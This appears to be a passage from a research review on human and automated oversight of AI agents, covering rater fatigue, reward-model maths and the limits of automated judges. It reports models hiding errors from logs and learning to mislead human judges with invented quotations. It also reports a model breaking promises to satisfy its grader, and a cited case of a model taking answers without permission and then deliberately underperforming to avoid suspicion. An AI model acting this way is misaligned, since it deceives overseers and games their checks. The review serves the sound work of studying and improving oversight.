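Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about these requests. In the survey, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most said they paid closer attention to requests to write or delete files. People may well overstate how careful they are in a survey.

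Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. The approval rate doesn't measure how often users approve requests they should reject, because careful users would also approve 93% if that share of the requests were harmless.

In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked fewer bad actions than case-by-case approval or an automated reviewer did, partly because participants set most of the rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running.

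Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite a comparison of oversight strategies for agents that operate a computer. The choice of strategy had more effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on how well they could correct them. Deciding when to involve a person may therefore prevent some problems without making that person much better at correcting the rest.

### Long sessions and rare faults

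People also become less reliable the longer they watch for something that seldom happens. Norman Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) tested observers who spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial, one step per second. The pointer jumped two steps at once twelve times in each half hour, and observers had to press a key when it did. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, 26% in the second, and between 26% and 28% after that. Observers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't show this decline.

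Mackworth's task was much duller than reading an agent's log, and his observers couldn't pause or go back. When raters set their own pace, their accuracy may therefore decline less. If it does decline in the same way, most of the loss would come early, so frequent breaks would help more than a shorter working day.

Even alert people miss more faults when faults are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In later experiments with simulated luggage scans, Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity mainly made people readier to answer "nothing there" and had little effect on how well they could tell scans with a target from scans without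 one.

The same researchers also found that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep a better criterion when they went back to searching for rare ones. A rating project could give raters similar practice on runs with known faults. It could also let raters change their last few answers, because Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found in 2007 that some misses were hasty key presses and that people corrected many of their misses when they had the chance.

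Faults were common in the experiments on agents. Four of the six programming tasks contained a defect, and at least half of the web agent's answers were wrong in the second and third studies. If only a few runs in a hundred are faulty, raters will probably catch a smaller share of the faults than participants did in these experiments.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising agents for months could also wear away the skills reviewers need. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Their argument draws largely on research into other kinds of automation, so it is uncertain how quickly people who rate agents would lose these skills.

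### Why most flagged runs may be sound

The invented rater described earlier raised more false alarms than true ones when 5% of clips were faulty, and the problem grows as faults become rarer. Take 10,000 runs, of which 2% are faulty, and a rater who catches 40% of the faults and wrongly flags 5% of the sound runs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 80 | 120 | 200 |
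| Sound runs | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| All runs | 570 | 9,430 | 10,000 |

The share of flagged runs that are really faulty is:

(0.02 × 0.40) / (0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.14

Only about 14% of the runs the rater flags are faulty. A pass isn't very informative either, since 1.3% of passed runs are faulty, compared with 2% of all runs. The rater's overall accuracy is 93.9%, below the 98% they would get by passing every run unread.

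A more suspicious rater with the same d′ (about 1.39) who caught 80% of the faults would also flag about 29% of the sound runs, and only 5% of that rater's flags would be correct.

Giving the rater better evidence, or a smaller set of runs in which faults are more common, would help more. If 20% of the runs in that set were faulty, two thirds of the original rater's flags would be right, but the rater would never see faults in the runs left out.

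### Finding the important moments

Software can also select moments within a run, so a reviewer doesn't have to read or watch all of it. But someone has to tell a search tool what to look for.

*PlaylistEval* (Islam and Song, 2026) tested this kind of search on collections of about 100 hours of online video, using questions that each depended on two moments far apart. The best search tool found the right segments only 37.9% of the time, but AI judges still did up to 10.5 percentage points better when a search tool chose their frames than when the frames were evenly spaced. The best judge picked the better of two answers in 75.4% of cases, while people agreed with the intended choice in 93.0% of a smaller sample.

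These were documentaries, dramas and podcasts, not recordings of agents, and an agent's log is easier to search because most of it is text. But the questions described the scenes the tool had to find, whereas a reviewer looking for a silent defect has no description of it. If a tool found the right moments 38% of the time, a reviewer who looked only at those it chose could catch at most 38% of the faults.

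With a timeline of the whole run, a reviewer depends less on guessing the fault in advance. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that divides a long run into labelled phases. The tool shows the phases alongside recorded events, such as messages from a human operator, and links each label to the part of the log it came from. Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate it on an agent trying to write a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to other agents 79 times. The run came to almost 13 million tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a short word).

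The timeline showed that the agents had spent most of their effort on operational work and writing the manuscript, and had done little sustained work on hypotheses. A reviewer would struggle to notice that by reading the log from start to finish. But one demonstration can't show whether the tool helps people catch more faults, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no such gain from linking their checklist to a log. The phase labels also come from language models. Pilditch and colleagues point out that several models can agree on a label and still be wrong, so the links to the original log are an important safeguard.

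### Labelling every step

People can label long runs consistently if they have enough time. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 67,264 labels on 305 tasks in which agents operated a computer. Each task had about nine subgoals that the agent had to complete in order. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step made progress on it or completed it.

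Annotators spent between five and 20 hours on each task. An experienced reviewer labelled the same run independently before giving them feedback. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.85 on whether a subgoal was possible to 0.99 on which subgoal a step served. These people had passed tests, trained for the job and previously spent at least six months annotating similar agents. Participants in the silent-defect experiment usually spent less than 15 minutes on a task, so the two groups' results don't contradict each other.

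The researchers then gave the same job to language models. The table compares people with the most capable judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The scores give equal weight to "yes" and "no" answers, and 100 is perfect:

| Question about each step | People | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent working on? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is that subgoal possible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
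| Did the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

Judging all 305 tasks cost about $250, or less than a dollar each. At that price, a developer could use the model to mark where each subgoal begins and ends, so that a person could jump to the part that needs checking. The model was much weaker at recognising impossible subgoals. It judged subgoals impossible in 5.1% of cases, compared with 15.3% for people, so a reviewer who relied on it could blame an agent for failing at an impossible subgoal.

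These scores slightly overstate the model's ability, because Wang and colleagues scored each answer only if the model had got the previous question right. The scores also measure how well the model labels steps in general, which is easier than finding the first error.

### Judging whole runs automatically

An automated judge can also give a single verdict on a run, and a developer could use these verdicts to decide which runs people should check. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on recordings of people, not agents, doing computer tasks, half of which took at least 121 steps. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. The researchers then swapped the recordings within each pair, so that each showed competent work that didn't quite satisfy the instruction shown with it. In one case, the instruction asked for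 a logo with a triangle, but the person had drawn a pentagon.

On a set of difficult cases, the best judge had a balanced accuracy of 80.9%, which is the average of its accuracy on sound and faulty runs. Three of the judges did as follows:

| Judge | Sound runs accepted | Faulty runs rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, using tools to inspect the run | 71.8% | 90.0% | 1.86 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, given the whole run at once | 93.8% | 61.5% | 1.83 |
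| Claude Opus 4.7, using tools to inspect the run | 76.7% | 75.4% | 1.42 |

GPT-5.5 and Qwen were about equally good at telling sound runs from faulty ones, but GPT-5.5 was much stricter, which makes it more useful for choosing runs to send to people. If it performed as it did here, then in a set of 10,000 runs with 200 faulty ones, it would flag about 2,940 runs, including 180 of the faulty ones. People would have 71% fewer runs to check, but only 6% of the flagged runs would be faulty, so raters would still be looking for rare faults.

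Real runs should be easier to judge on average, because Lù and colleagues chose cases that three other models often got wrong. GPT-5.5 reached 92.6% on the easier set, and more capable models have come out since. But the swapped recordings don't include common agent failures such as getting stuck in a loop. Judges also had particular trouble identifying harmful side effects, where the agent completed the requested work but something else went wrong. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 accepted a run in which the agent posted an unrequested update to a company-wide channel.

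The reference decisions are less certain than those in *OSWorld-Pro*. Reviewers excluded 327 of the 850 recordings shown with their original instructions because they couldn't confirm that the result was right, even though the same person had written and performed the task. They spent about 15 minutes on each of the 850 swapped cases and kept them all. Lù and colleagues didn't measure how often independent reviewers agreed, so some of the judges' apparent errors could be errors in the labels.

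People should record their own answer before they see an automated judge's verdict, to avoid the kind of deference seen in football's video reviews. They could still see which parts of the log the judge marked as important, although that would also steer their attention.

Developers can find out how lenient an AI judge is by checking a sample of its verdicts by hand. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich did this for a model that judged whether the action log supported an agent's claims about its work. The model had accepted 37 of the 63 claims that a human reader considered unsupported. After that, they drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

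## What rater errors do to the trained agent

If a person checking an agent's finished work misses a fault, one bad result gets through. If their rating is used in training, the error also changes what the reward model scores highly, and the harm depends on whether other raters make the same mistake.

### From a choice to a reward

A reward model gives each clip a score, R. Most projects connect these scores to raters' choices with a formula called the Bradley-Terry model:

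P(A preferred) = sigmoid(R(A) − R(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. Each choice carries a penalty of −ln(P), where P is the probability the formula gave it.

One slip can distort the scores badly. Suppose A leads B by 6 and a rater clicks on B by accident. The formula gave that choice a probability of about 0.25%, so the penalty is 6, and training pushes the two scores together to reduce it. A second version of the formula allows for raters who flip their answer at random with probability e:

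P(A preferred) = e + (1 − 2e) × sigmoid(R(A) − R(B))

With e = 0.05, the penalty for a rater's mistake can't exceed 3, however far apart the scores are. Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten is random, which gives the same value of e because a random answer is wrong half the time.

Randomly flipping a fraction e of answers weakens the signal but doesn't reverse it while e is below one half. If A leads by 2, 88% of error-free raters choose A. That falls to 73% with e = 0.2 and 58% with e = 0.4, so most raters still choose A. At e = 0.5 the answers carry no information, and above that most of them favour the worse option.

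Rater errors weaken the training signal, so more labels are needed to detect it. For closely matched clips, an error rate of e multiplies the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)². That is 1.6 times as many labels at a 10% error rate, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

### What a vote can and can't repair

If five raters are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 84% of the time:

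0.7⁵ + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.84

Five labels can be more useful spread across five pairs than combined into a majority vote on one. By the rule above, one majority label with 16% errors is worth about 0.45 error-free labels, while five single labels on different pairs, each with 30% errors, are worth about 0.8 in total. The reward model pools evidence across pairs, which already averages out some of the raters' errors. Voting makes more sense when each answer matters individually, as in an audit.

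Majority voting helps less if raters share a blocked view. Suppose that in 20% of pairs a robot's arm hides a fault and makes every rater prefer the worse clip. In the other 80%, each rater is right 87.5% of the time. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall, but a vote of five is right only 79% of the time, and adding more raters cannot raise that above 80%.

In the blocked pairs, the error rate e is effectively 1, so the reward model learns to score the worse clip higher. A developer who knew only the overall error rate of 30% would wrongly conclude that e was safely below one half in these pairs too.

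### Experiments with simulated mistakes

Researchers often study label errors by replacing people with programs that are given the task's true reward and designed to make mistakes. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built several simulated raters with one flaw each. One flipped 10% of its answers. Another was short-sighted, giving each step 90% of the weight of the next, so a step 20 places before the end counted 12% as much as the last. Two standard training methods often did poorly when simulated raters gave wrong labels.

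Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, tested higher error rates, using a training method designed to cope with them. The number of labels for each task stayed the same as the error rate rose from 10% to 30%. The error-free results come from a separate test:

| Task | No errors | 10% errors | 20% errors | 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot walking (score) | 959 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
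| Four-legged robot walking (score) | 678 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Robot arm pressing a button (success) | 100% | 99.9% | 92.2% | 38.8% |
| Robot arm hammering (success) | 56% | 46.5% | 41.2% | 1.8% |

Performance on all four tasks fell most when the error rate rose from 20% to 30%. The rule for closely matched clips predicts that a project needs about 2.25 times as many labels at 30% as at 20%. Doubling the labels at 30% recovered much of the lost performance in the three tasks where Cheng and colleagues tried it, raising the scores on two tasks to 741 and 301 and the success rate on the button-pressing task to 80%.

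One filtering method compares each label with the reward model's own prediction. It ignores labels that disagree strongly with the prediction, and reverses a label if the reward model gave it less than about a 1 in 1,000 chance. This helps against random rating mistakes. But if most raters are fooled by the same illusion, the reward model will learn their mistake, and the filter could then discard or reverse the labels of the few raters who saw the fault.

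Raters also differ from one another. Xue, An and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences*, simulated 100 raters with error rates between 0% and 20% and varying degrees of short-sightedness and randomness. With these raters, a standard method's score on the two-legged walking task fell from about 1,000 to about 500. Xue and colleagues recovered almost all of this loss by keeping the predicted rewards within a narrow range and combining several reward models, giving more weight to the more confident ones.

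### Mistakes by real raters

Real raters can be much less accurate than these simulated ones. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to help train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their 100 labels contradicted a reward formula written by experts, yet the robot learned to do several backflips in a row.

If those errors had been random, 100 labels would have been worth only about four error-free ones, which seems far too few to teach a backflip. The students probably made most of their mistakes on nearly equal pairs, where a wrong label does little harm. They may also have had good reasons to disagree with the formula.

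*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports even more disagreement. People compared clips of a simulated hand manipulating a pen, and their choices contradicted the task's true reward 60% of the time in one set of comparisons and 55% in another. Random choices would contradict it about 50% of the time, so at least in the first set, people may have been judging by something the reward didn't measure.

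Labels that disagree with a task's reward can still be useful. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on crowd workers' comparisons for one of these pen tasks. With one training method, these agents scored 57 with one type of reward model and 66 with another, while agents trained on labels computed from the true reward scored 50 and 64. The two projects may not have used the same human labels. Yuan and colleagues' agents also learned from recordings of people doing the task, which can keep an agent's behaviour sensible even when its reward is poor.

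### When appearance is cheaper than quality

Systematic errors do more damage because training can make them more common. Suppose raters respond to a run's true quality, Q, and also to something that merely looks like quality, A:

rated score = Q + w × A

Suppose the rated score is the agent's true quality plus half its appearance, and the same amount of training can raise quality by 1 or appearance by 4. Improving quality adds 1 to the score, while improving appearance adds 2. Training therefore favours appearance, and the agent's true quality may not improve at all.

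Whether an agent can more easily get better at the task or just look better to raters can change during training. A robot that can't pick anything up may gain most by learning to close its fingers. Once it can grip most objects, further progress is slow, and it may be easier to improve how the grip looks on camera. A developer could therefore see real progress for a long time before the agent began to exploit the raters' mistake. In the false grasp example, it was easier to improve the appearance from early on.

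### Learning from raters who see part of a run

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what happens when raters can't see everything an agent does. In their theory, a rater sees part of a run, such as a log, forms a belief about what happened, and compares runs based on that belief. Standard training treats these comparisons as if the rater had seen everything, so the reward model learns how good a run looks to the rater.

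Raters can overestimate some runs and underestimate others. Averaged over everything an agent does:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

If the agent that looks best to raters has a lower true value than the agent that really is best, raters must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices real value to stop raters underestimating it. Their proof assumes that the same events always look the same to raters.

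They illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from the log. The following numbers are invented. The installation fails half the time. Success is worth 10, a visible failure −5, and a hidden failure −6 because the user discovers it later. When the log shows nothing, the rater thinks it equally likely that the agent hid a failure (−6) or never tried (0), so values the run at −3.

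| Agent's policy | True value of a failure | Apparent value of a failure | Average true value | Average apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show errors | −5 | −5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Hide errors | −6 | −3 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

Training on this rater's choices favours hiding errors, even though the rater already suspects the agent of hiding them half the time. Showing errors would look better to the rater only if they were more than 83% sure that a blank log meant a hidden failure.

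Too much suspicion causes the opposite problem. Suppose an agent can install a second package silently, which is worth 10, or install it with a long log, which is worth 8 because the log wastes the rater's time. If the rater thinks a blank log means success only 10% of the time, they will value the silent installation at 1, and training will favour the long log. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

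### Training on people's approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested something similar with real people. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common name for feedback-based training.) They used two models that were small even then, so the results are a poor guide to current models. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote short programs.

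For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The judges didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

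| Training reward | Change in approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but judges approved their work more often and missed many more of their mistakes. The judges spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort doesn't explain the change. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a judge wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the judge's tests, and the code was harder to read. The question-answering model became better at defending wrong answers with invented or selective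 quotations.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reports that the software had cut the passages so short that roughly 87% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model did not receive the passages. The first model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score only how convincing the first model's arguments sounded.

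Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the general-preference reward with a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

The original figures probably overstate how much ordinary training on approval misleads people. But people did approve more wrong outputs from the trained models, so the experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that a judge who can't see the relevant evidence may reward persuasiveness, and that real people may then find the trained model's outputs persuasive too. This fits the theory of Lang and colleagues.

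### Models that side with their grader

More recent evidence concerns models that take account of how a grader will score them. A robot hand that learns by trial and error can exploit a camera's blind spot only after finding it by chance, but a language model may already have information about graders and could use it to choose its actions.

In July 2026, OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published a test of this, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its training, before any safety training, and trained two copies of each on opposite sets of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other set swapped those preferences.

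Both copies then faced a coding task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%.

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training. Across 14 other coding evaluations, the model also increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers, though the trend varied in strength. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve a grader, the model's choices changed comparatively little over training, so later versions weren't just more easily influenced by documents.

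Training that rewards cheating may make this worse. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted its behaviour towards the grader's preferences by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. They also cite 2025 experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat in training also misbehaved in other situations.

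These experiments mostly used automatic graders, so they don't show that agents have learned to exploit human raters' perceptual errors. But a model could apply the same strategy to people. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which the model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

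Better labels alone may not be enough to remove a model's tendency to follow the grader. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model with this tendency behaves exactly like one that does what the developer intended, so training does not favour the model that follows the developer's intent.

### Remedies inside training

A developer who knows what raters could see can build that into the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. The adjusted method found the best policy in three of four test cases where standard training failed, although the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

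In the fourth case, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent has turned off error messages, so the rater's choices can't show how much the rater would dislike this. Real raters' beliefs are also hard to know. Showing some raters the full run would provide information that no adjustment can recover.

Letting raters answer "can't tell" or "equal" is simpler. Forcing a choice between two nearly equal clips pushes their scores apart, while a tie pulls them together. Lee and colleagues found that simulated raters who could skip or declare ties sometimes trained a four-legged robot better than raters who always picked the truly better clip. In a similar test by Cheng and colleagues, a standard method scored 620 with forced choices, 743 with ties and 776 with skips, but results varied so much between runs that these differences could be due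 to chance.

The simulated raters used the true reward to decide when to skip. Human raters can skip only when they notice that they are unsure, and the programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident.

Another option is to give reliable raters more weight. If raters' errors are independent and a rater's error rate is e, the best weight for that rater's vote is:

weight = ln((1 − e) / e)

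A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85. The first rater outvotes two of the second kind, but not three. A developer needs many clips with known answers to estimate these weights, because a rater who gets 18 out of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 97%.

Yuan and colleagues tested a simpler version on clips of simulated driving. They gave crowd workers five worked examples and discarded labels from workers who did badly on clips that experts had already judged. The examples and the filter each improved accuracy, and the remaining labels agreed with the experts' 98% of the time. But if a misleading camera angle had fooled the experts, the filter would have discarded labels from workers who judged those clips correctly.

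Raters can also wait to judge an action until its consequences are known. This would expose a hidden installation failure as soon as the user tried to run the program. But it can reward luck, as in Knox and colleagues' example of buying a lottery ticket that happens to win. To reduce this problem in a simulator, a developer could restart from the same point many times and show raters how the decision usually turns out.

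The regret model of Knox and colleagues also accounts for consequences, by factoring in the agent's situation at the end of a clip. Agents trained with it usually did better than agents trained with the standard formula, including when people provided the labels.

Where possible, developers can measure whether an agent's work is correct instead of relying on human judgment. When Wen and colleagues trained their models on true correctness rather than imitated human approval, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. The measurement has to be thorough, however, because the reward that produced the misleading programs was also measured automatically, but with only two simple tests.

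### What checkable outcomes leave to people

Many current agents train mainly on outcomes that software can check, which removes many of the problems described here. A program that compares a database with the customer's request has no flash-lag effect, doesn't get tired, and can inspect every run.

But people still decide what the software checks. If a programmer forgets to test for deleted files, the test misses that fault in every run it grades, whereas a rater who overlooks a deleted file mislabels one run. An agent can also learn to follow an automatic grader at the expense of what its developers want, as the late version of o3 did.

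People also have to judge qualities that nobody has managed to measure, such as whether a robot handled a patient gently or whether an agent should have asked before sending an email. They must search the highest-scoring runs for faults that the automatic check was not designed to find. Software does much of the easy checking, so the cases left for people are probably harder than average.
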